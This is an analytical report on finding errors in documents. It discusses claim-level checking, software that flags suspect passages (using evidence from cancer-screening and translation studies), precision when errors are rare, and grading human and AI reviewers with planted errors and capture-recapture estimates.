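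In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed possible errors suggested by an AI model and added the real ones to existing human annotations. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original annotations had included at most 76% of the errors.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers find more of the same known errors when they check a text claim by claim than when they read it as a whole. The nearest comparison is He and colleagues' test of AI reviewers, in which working section by section raised both recall and false alarms.

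### What splitting a text leaves out

A text's error rate depends on how finely the text is split. If a sentence makes five claims and one is false, only a fifth of its claims are wrong, but the whole sentence counts as false. Bouchard and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were 72% correct when they counted claims and 46% correct when they counted sentences. Two error rates are comparable only if the researchers split the text in the same way.

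Splitting can also change the meaning of a text. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a claim may be true after splitting yet misrepresent the original. For example, "sales rose because the company cut prices" might become "sales rose" and "the company cut prices". Both can be true even if the price cut had nothing to do with the rise in sales.

Some claims never get a label. SAFE drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports critics' argument that this step removes many checkable claims. Masimov and colleagues' system automatically treated claims about an individual patient as unverifiable because a general guideline cannot confirm them, so errors in those claims could not count against the model.

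A list of the claims in a text can't include what the text omits. A clinical note could have perfect claim-level accuracy and still leave out the patient's allergy. Finding omissions requires a separate list of facts that the text should contain. Fox and colleagues' AI judge made such a list from each transcript. Kocmi and colleagues instead gave annotators a tag for missing content, which works for translation because the source text shows what should be there.

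Contradictions between distant passages can be harder to catch when a reviewer checks each claim separately. Checking will expose the error if a report gives a company's sales as $40 million on one page and $50 million on another, because the reviewer can compare each figure with the accounts. But if a forecast assumes 2% inflation in one chapter and 5% in another, the reviewer could accept both, since either might be reasonable. The impossible percentage in the heart study that Cole and colleagues used also looks plausible until the reader knows the size of the group.

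## Marking suspect passages for the reviewer

Software that checks claims can also guide a human reviewer by marking the passages most likely to be wrong. The reviewer then decides what to correct. This practice, called span-level flagging, divides a document into a small part where errors are dense and a large part where they are rarer than in the document as a whole.

Suppose 20 of a report's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the software flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It then flags 16 wrong claims and 49 correct ones, so about a quarter of the 65 flagged claims are wrong. The 935 unflagged claims contain the other four errors, or about one in 234, compared with one in 50 for the whole report.

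If 80% of the errors are inside flagged passages, and the reviewer catches 90% of those and 40% of the rest, overall recall is 80%. If the flags lead the reviewer to skim the unflagged text and catch only 10% of the errors there, overall recall falls to 74%. A reviewer who would have caught 75% without flags then does slightly worse with them.

More generally, if the software flags a share *s* of the errors, overall recall is

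*s* × *r*<sub>in</sub> + (1 − *s*) × *r*<sub>out</sub>,

where *r*<sub>in</sub> and *r*<sub>out</sub> are the reviewer's recall inside and outside the flags. In the example, the flags help as long as recall outside them stays above 15%. If the software flagged only half of the errors, recall outside would have to stay above 60%, so the reviewer would need to read the unflagged text nearly as carefully as before. That may be hard, because the low-prevalence effect, if it carries over to text, lowers recall wherever errors become rarer.

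### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

For more than two decades, radiologists have used *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested what happens when the marks are wrong. In one experiment, 20 people without medical training searched breast scans, 10% of which showed a cancer. A red box marked 60% of the cancers correctly. For another 20% of the cancers, the box was in the wrong place, and for the remaining 20% there was no box.

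When the boxes appeared together with the scan, people missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers but 29% of cancers overall, so they must have missed about 40% or more of the others. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, report that people in an earlier experiment missed more cancers when a box was absent or misplaced than when they never had boxes, which suggests that the boxes caused some of the misses here too. Recall outside the marks can therefore fall below its unaided level, as assumed in the example.

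Warning people about the software does not solve the problem. Kunar and Watson told one group to ignore the boxes because they were often wrong, and told another group to use them. When half of the scans showed a cancer, the warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, but not reliably fewer when there was no box. When 10% of the scans showed a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

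Telling people that an image looks clear seems to make them miss more cancers. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people search scans with a message beside the image instead of a box on it. Some people saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer. Others saw one with every scan, such as "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when it didn't. The second group missed more cancers. A document checker that puts a green tick beside every claim it accepts could have the same effect.

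The participants in these experiments were not radiologists, and they typically spent a second or two on each scan. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on a report may rely less on the marks, or may rely on them more as time passes.

### Highlights in translations and code

Professional translators often correct machine translations. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 of them corrected machine-translated medical abstracts and social media posts, 12 in Italian and 12 in Dutch. In each language, three translators saw plain text, and the other nine were split evenly among three kinds of highlights. The first kind marked passages that at least two of three earlier translators had changed. The second marked words the translation model was uncertain about, and the third came from a separate model trained to find errors.

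The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the texts, for example by deleting the "no" from "no significant differences". They also had other translators count the major errors left in a sample of the corrected texts. Before correction, the sample contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

| Highlights | Planted errors fixed | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
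| None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Trained error detector | 60% | 28 | 30 |

Translators with highlights fixed more of the planted errors, but part of the gain comes from a single document with three wrong acronyms that nobody without highlights fixed. Excluding those three errors reduces the gain from 16–19 percentage points to 8–13. The counts of remaining errors show no consistent benefit. In Italian, translators with either kind of automated highlight left more major errors than those without highlights, though with three translators per group, one careless person could account for the difference.

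The planted errors also allow a rough comparison of recall inside and outside the highlights. The trained detector highlighted six of the errors in both languages, and translators who saw its highlights fixed 78% of these, compared with 61% for those who saw none. It highlighted three errors in neither language, and translators fixed 36% of these when they saw its highlights and 39% when they saw none. So highlighting an error helped translators fix it. The highlights did no clear harm to recall elsewhere, but three errors are far too few to rule out a drop.

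Translators also fixed only 60% of the errors highlighted by the uncertainty method, well short of the 90% in the example. The method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, but its highlights covered 16–20% of the text, much of it correct. Several translators complained that highlights were often wrong, and at least one translator in one group reported deciding to ignore them and check every sentence.

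The Dutch results are only weak evidence that translators with highlights neglected unmarked text. In the social media posts, those with highlights changed 7–11% of the unmarked text, while those without changed 15–17% of the same text. One heavy editor probably explains most of this difference. Of the three Dutch translators without highlights, one changed 32% of the text in these posts, and the other two changed 7% and 18%. In Italian, translators with highlights changed more of the unmarked text than those without.

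Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested the detection of unmarked errors more directly. They hired 21 professional translators to find errors in German translations that GPT-4 had already marked up. They also replaced words with nonsense, as in Kocmi's test, and deliberately left the nonsense unmarked. The translators marked 71% of it, compared with 56% without AI help.

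This looks like evidence that marks can help reviewers find a larger share of the errors outside the marked passages, but a second measure points the other way. Translators scored the damaged version below the original 76% of the time with AI help, down from 86% without it. Seeing the AI's highlights may have led them to highlight more of the errors they noticed, without noticing more. Nonsense is also much easier to spot than a wrong figure in a well-formed sentence.

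The translators marked no errors in 88% of the passages where GPT-4 had marked none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI missed little, and suggest skipping such passages to save nearly a quarter of the work. But translators who trusted the AI and skimmed those passages would have produced the same result. The annotations were meant for ranking translation systems, and skipping these passages hardly changed the ranking, but it would be risky for someone who has to find every error in a document.

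An early experiment with code showed that the choice of what to highlight matters. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code with no highlights, with highlights on the words the model had been least likely to choose, or with highlights on the words a programmer was most likely to edit. Highlighting the likely edits made people faster and their edits more targeted. A word the model was unlikely to choose is often just an unusual one, such as a variable name. Targeted edits help only if the highlights cover the real errors.

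### Precision when errors are rare

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged claim is wrong are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the software's recall to its false-flag rate. In the opening example, the odds before the flag are 1 to 49 and the ratio is 80% to 5%, or 16. The odds after a flag are therefore 16 to 49, so the precision (the share of flags that are right) is about 25%.

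Now suppose the drafter improves, so that only two claims in 1,000 are wrong, while the checking software stays the same. The software still flags about 50 correct claims but only 1.6 errors on average, so precision falls to 3%. Restoring precision to 25% would require a false-flag rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the original. Precision may fall further if the better drafter makes subtler errors, because the software will probably catch a smaller share of them.

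Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show in *HALLMARK* how much this matters for software that checks reference lists. They tested such software on 2,526 references, some genuine and others with faults such as an invented paper, the wrong authors or a slightly altered title. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, a share they consider realistic for conference papers.

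| Checker | Faulty references flagged, of 20 | Correct references flagged, of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.2 | 688 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8 | 36 | 35% |

The last row is a best case, because Kim and colleagues built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The tool looks up each reference in databases and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model. None of the independent checkers exceeded 16%. The models are not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may raise fewer false flags, but by Bayes' rule the share of their flags that are correct will still fall as errors become rarer.

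Even a 2% error rate may overstate how often references are wholly invented. The company GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and a later analysis covered 100 of them. If the papers had 40 references each, about one reference in 2,000 was invented, and Gemini's precision would be about 0.5%. The true rate is probably higher, since an audit misses some inventions and does not count real papers cited with the wrong details.

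Kim and colleagues argue that the false-flag rate largely determines whether a checker is usable, because a person has to examine every flag. That is reasonable when reviewers are short of time or when a flag amounts to accusing an author of misconduct. But the checker with the best precision missed more than half of the faulty references. Switching from Gemini to Claude Opus would mean examining about 110 more references and finding eight or nine more faults, or about one fault per 13 checks. Random checking would take about 50 checks per fault.

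Breast screening has used marking systems with much lower precision. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system set to make about 2.5 false marks per woman. If three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, the system makes roughly 2,500 false marks for those three or four cancers. Radiologists can dismiss most such marks at a glance, but a reviewer may need several minutes to check a flagged figure against its source.

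Imprecise marks can still be useful. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that radiologists in a study by Freer and Ulissey rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, yet the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. The share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Lehman and colleagues later compared results across many screening centres and found no improvement from the software, so Freer and Ulissey's result may not be typical.

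### When and how to show flags

US regulators require radiologists to read a scan before they see the software's marks. Kunar's experiment offers some support for this order. People who always saw the boxes after giving a first answer missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared with the scan, and they made no more false alarms. The whole benefit came from cancers with a misplaced box. These people missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%), and their miss rate for unmarked cancers was not reliably lower.

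That benefit has two possible explanations. People may have found the cancer before a misplaced box could distract them. Or they may have seen the box, assumed they had overlooked something and changed their answer to "yes", which counted as finding the cancer even if they were looking at the wrong place. Kunar leans towards the second explanation, and people did spend only about half a second on their second look. But if they had just trusted the boxes more, false alarms should have risen too. An experiment that required people to point to the cancer could settle this.

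Knowing that marks will follow may also make the first reading less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image on the first reading than people who had no software. If the marks are optional, people may not look at them. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could choose to see the boxes after answering but did so for only 34% of scans. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically.

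Flags can also show degrees of suspicion, for instance with darker shading for claims more likely to be wrong. According to a 2017 paper by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, which Patterson and Kunar cite, graded marks can be more effective than all-or-nothing ones. Patterson and Kunar's experiment compared two wordings, "Cancer Present" and "Cancer Likely". "Cancer Present" widened the gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers, but people who saw it were also better at telling scans with cancer from those without. Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment does not show whether people would use graded marks well.

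A graded display also needs confidence levels that suit the documents under review. In the main part of Kim and colleagues' benchmark, 54% of references are faulty. Suppose that when a checker reports 80% confidence that a reference in this material is faulty, it is right 80% of the time. In documents where only 2% of references are faulty, the same evidence would mean a probability of about 6%. Developers who calibrate a checker on error-rich test material therefore have to adjust its confidence before reviewers see it.

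Ranking passages from most to least suspect avoids having to choose a threshold in advance. The reviewer starts at the top and stops when further checks are no longer worth the time. The programmers in Vasconcelos's experiment asked for a similar ability to adjust how much the software highlighted. But a ranking makes it easy to stop too soon, and reading passages out of order makes it harder to notice that two of them contradict each other. The experiments described here tested marks rather than rankings, so they provide no direct evidence on these effects.

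An organisation could also require reviewers to check a random sample of the unflagged text. In the opening example, if a reviewer checks 100 of the 935 unflagged claims, there is only a 36% chance that the sample will include any of the four errors. But over 20 similar reports, the samples would contain eight or nine errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many the software misses.

Finding unmarked errors may also keep reviewers from trusting the software too much. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before a passage of unmarked nonsense and 73% in the document just after it. They became more sceptical of the marks, but these figures don't show whether they also read the unmarked text more carefully.

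## Grading reviewers with planted errors

An organisation that relies on reviewers, whether people or AI models, needs to know how many errors they miss. The easiest grades to collect are a poor measure of this when most of the material is correct. If 98% of the claims in a report are true, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time while missing every error.

Approval rates also don't measure how well reviewers detect errors. If 20 of a report's 1,000 claims are false, a reviewer who rejects 20 claims at random has the same 98% approval rate as one who rejects exactly the 20 false ones, but will usually catch none of them. Agreement between reviewers is misleading too. If two reviewers each catch 10 of the 20 errors, with five in common and no false alarms, they agree on 99% of the claims even though each missed half of the errors.

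Counting comments mostly measures how much a reviewer writes. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and had AI systems review them. Farrag ran one of these systems, a multi-stage review tool from Google, in two configurations. The wordier configuration made about nine more comments per document that matched no planted defect, but it found 47% of the defects, compared with 45% for the other. Nobody checked the extra comments, so some may have identified real problems.

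Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that a reviewer can also inflate precision by dropping doubtful findings, and that the resulting figure does not show how many of those findings were real.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors there were to find. In 1972, Mills proposed estimating this number for computer programs with a method now known as *error seeding*. As Aurigemma and Panko describe it, one member of a testing team plants errors in a program and another looks for them.

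Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a report, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 9 natural errors. The reviewer's recall on planted errors is 75%. If recall on natural errors is the same, the 9 found are three quarters of the total, so the report had about 12 natural errors and about 3 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for recall runs from 51% to 91%, so anywhere from one to nine natural errors could remain.

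*Capture-recapture* estimates how many errors reviewers have missed without planting any. Biologists developed it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. For a document, two reviewers work separately and then compare their lists. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a recall of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the document has about 20. The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about 4 remain.

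If one reviewer finds *a* errors and another finds *b*, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreading in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025).

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, but reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors. For example, a report might have ten easy errors that each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of catching, and ten hard ones that each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and about 8 of them are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 12. Together the reviewers have found nearly 12 different errors, so the report seems to have almost none left, but about 8 remain.

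Every defect in Farrag's study was planted, so its results allow a test against a known total. The table compares three pooled reviews by Claude Opus with one multi-stage review of each document. The estimates are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of defect | Found by pooled reviews | Found by multi-stage review | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
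| Visible in the document | 131 | 112 | 112 | 131 | 141 |
| Decision left out | 98 | 76 | 67 | 111 | 141 |
| All defects | 230 | 190 | 179 | 244 | 423 |

For decisions left out of the document, the capture-recapture estimate implies that 4 remained undetected, but 34 did. For all defects together, it implies that 3 remained, but 182 did. Most of those 182 conflicted with requirements that appeared only in a conversation the reviewers never saw, and capture-recapture cannot count errors that no reviewer can detect.

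The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the tables and the other on the prose, because they will find few errors in common.

More elaborate versions relax some of these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models that let errors vary in how hard they are to find, reviewers vary in skill, or both. But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors, which few organisations can spare for one report.

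Adding AI reviewers may not help much if they share blind spots. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions, by people and AI models, about which records belonged in a literature review. Of 316 records that did belong, seven were included in only one set, always one made by people, so combining the AI models' lists would still have missed all seven.

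### Planted errors that are too easy

Seeding avoids the problem of shared misses only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. If the reviewer who caught 75% of the planted errors catches only 45% of natural errors, the 9 natural errors found are out of 20, and 11 remain instead of 3.

The best direct comparison of real and artificial bugs is in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which had 12 AI models review code that describes computer hardware. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which a program had made by changing a single operation. A seeding estimate based on the artificial bugs would have predicted about 9 missed real bugs. Mahmud suggests that the real bugs were harder to catch because other AI models had written them into code that looked right, whereas an artificial bug changes one visible symbol.

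Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a larger gap. They tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. It withheld 70–100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 44% of the wrong answers the AI model had produced itself. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of the original correct answers, before errors were planted in them, so part of its apparent skill at catching planted errors was a general tendency to withhold answers.

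AI reviewers of scientific papers show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), the best system found more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, but only 16–26% of the errors that had led authors to withdraw real papers, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a match. The comparison is loose because the planted errors were in AI papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics. Planted errors can also stand out from the surrounding text. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that about a third did not fit.

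Planted errors may measure people's detection rates more accurately than software's. In Aurigemma and Panko's study, students found natural spreadsheet errors about as often as people usually find planted ones. Two error-checking programs usefully flagged errors in the same spreadsheets only 5 times out of 970 chances, though such programs had caught 50–80% of planted errors in earlier studies. Those studies had mostly planted the types of error that the programs were designed to detect.

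Making planted errors harder to detect does not guarantee that they are realistic. Litvak found that AI reviewers caught the first set of planted errors immediately, so Litvak had to delete text from the papers to create harder ones. A record of real mistakes in similar documents is a better source of errors to plant.

Someone also has to check that each planted or collected error is a real error. Mahmud removed six supposed bugs that were harmless quirks of the testing software. They had accounted for half of all misses.

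### How many planted errors a grade needs

If a reviewer's true recall is *p* and the test contains *n* planted errors, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a reviewer catches 80% of errors in the long run, a test with 10 planted errors measures that recall with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the reviewer will often score 70% or 90%. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 5 points takes about 246 planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one reviewer with 80% recall and another with 70%, a test needs roughly 290 errors per reviewer, or somewhat fewer if both review the same errors.

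Reusing a few planted errors many times cannot replace using a larger set of different errors. Kwon ran several versions of an AI code reviewer three times on each of eight pieces of code, each with a planted defect. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If each version's 24 runs are treated as independent tests, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017). But runs on the same code usually gave the same result, and when Kwon treated each piece of code as one unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625. Kwon concluded that the experiment needed 12 to 25 pieces of code rather than more runs on the same eight. Ahr's proofreading experiment had the same weakness because it tested 36 readers on each set of errors.

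### A test changes the error density

The imaginary financial report had two errors in 400 figures. Planting 20 more raises its error density from 5 to 55 per 1,000 figures. If density affects recall, the reviewer's grade will not apply to ordinary reports. A reviewer who has found eight errors by page 15 may also guess that the report is a test.

In Peltier and Becker's letter search, students found 58% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%. Those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the other (r = 0.67). Each condition had only 27 targets, so noise probably lowered this correlation somewhat. If the same holds for documents, a test with many planted errors can help an organisation choose between reviewers, but it will overstate the share of errors they catch in normal work.

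The alternative is to plant errors sparsely, but with one error per report, it takes 246 reports to get a margin of error of 5 points. Sparse planting is easier with AI reviewers, which can review several versions of a document without remembering the previous one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper to keep the density low. A person who reviewed all three copies would soon notice what had changed.

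### Whether planted targets improve detection

If reviewers miss errors because they seldom see any, planting some might make them more alert, in addition to measuring their recall. This works in image search under some conditions.

In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, people found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%, without making more false alarms. The gain did not clearly depend on telling people whether they had found the extra targets, although people who got this feedback did better overall. In another experiment, all of the extra targets were the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Planting typing errors in a report may therefore not help reviewers detect invented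 references.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether inserted targets could replace a second reader. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each scan, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe had volunteers search simulated scans this way, with targets in 4% of them. In the alternative, only one volunteer searched each scan, and the volunteers used the time saved to search *catch trials*, extra scans that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of scans with targets to 44%, and the volunteers knew why these scans had been added.

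With targets that resembled tumours, catch trials raised the hit rate but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Sensitivity was roughly the same as with double reading, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment. The comparison was also with two readers, so catch trials might still help someone who works alone.

The two studies' results probably differ because a T is easy to recognise, whereas the simulated tumours were easy to confuse with the background. Becker's volunteers made hardly any false alarms in any condition, so they could search more readily for targets without mistaking other things for them. Many errors in documents are more like the tumours, since a surprising figure or a vague claim may be correct. Planting errors may therefore lead reviewers to report more correct passages as well as more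 errors.

Airports already test screeners during real work with *threat image projection*, which many countries require. The system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below the standard have to take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system had higher detection rates than those without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. This is weak evidence that the projected images raised detection rates, since airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. Governments also keep the performance data secret.

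A planted error stays in the report until somebody removes it, unlike the image of a gun projected into a luggage scan, which disappears when the screener has finished with the bag. Whoever plants errors therefore has to keep a list of them and restore the correct text before the report goes out, including wherever the reviewer missed an error.

### Gold questions

Companies that pay many people online to label text or images often mix in *gold questions*, whose answers they already know. They use workers' scores on these questions to decide whose labels to keep. To expose workers who approve everything, the gold questions need a much higher share of false claims than the real work, and companies should score true and false claims separately.

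Short tests often give the wrong result. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, a worker who gets 70% of such questions right passes 38% of the time, while one who gets 85% right fails 18% of the time. Gold questions also tend to be easy, because companies are most certain of the answers to clear cases. A worker can pass them all and still miss subtle errors. Workers who see the same gold questions repeatedly may learn to recognise them, so the company has to keep writing new ones.

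### A scorecard for reviewers

The evidence supports reporting recall by error severity and position, along with false alarms and the density of planted errors. The table shows an example for a hypothetical reviewer who checks 60 reports, each with 400 claims and two planted errors.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors found, first half of report | 27 of 30 (90%) | 73–98% |
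| Serious errors found, second half | 21 of 30 (70%) | 51–85% |
| Minor errors found, first half | 18 of 30 (60%) | 41–77% |
| Minor errors found, second half | 12 of 30 (40%) | 23–59% |
| False alarms per report | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Planted errors per 1,000 claims | 5 | – |

This reviewer's overall recall is 65%, but individual rows range from 40% to 90%. The intervals are wide even after 60 reports, so any one row is weak evidence. With both severities combined, the reviewer found 75% of the errors in the first half and 55% in the second, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Asking the reviewer to start some reports from the end might help. The comparison is fair only if whoever plants the errors assigns each one to a half at random, because otherwise the second half may contain harder errors.

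Severity needs a definition that does not depend on how easy an error is to spot. Teo and colleagues used an AI model to map how each paper's statements supported one another, and graded each planted error by how many steps it was from a main claim. Recall mostly fell as that distance grew, so a reviewer with low overall recall may still be good at catching the errors that would change a reader's conclusions.

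Grades should include false alarms as well as recall, because false alarms can be the main difference between reviewers. Eleven of the 12 models that Mahmud tested missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Counting a human reviewer's false alarms means checking every reported error that nobody planted, since some will be errors that were already in the text.

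A planted error should count as found only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, one of Mahmud's models, labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Mistakes can also occur when matching comments to errors. Farrag measured this by giving the AI judges descriptions of sham defects that nobody had planted. The judges credited the multi-stage reviewer with finding 11 of 282 shams in its final reports, and 24 when they also had its longer reports from earlier stages. A reviewer who writes more comments can therefore gain some credit by accident.

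The density of planted errors shows how closely the test resembled the reviewer's usual work. How many errors get through also depends on the density of naturally occurring errors, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) advises against comparing reductions in the remaining error rate across sets of material with different shares of errors.
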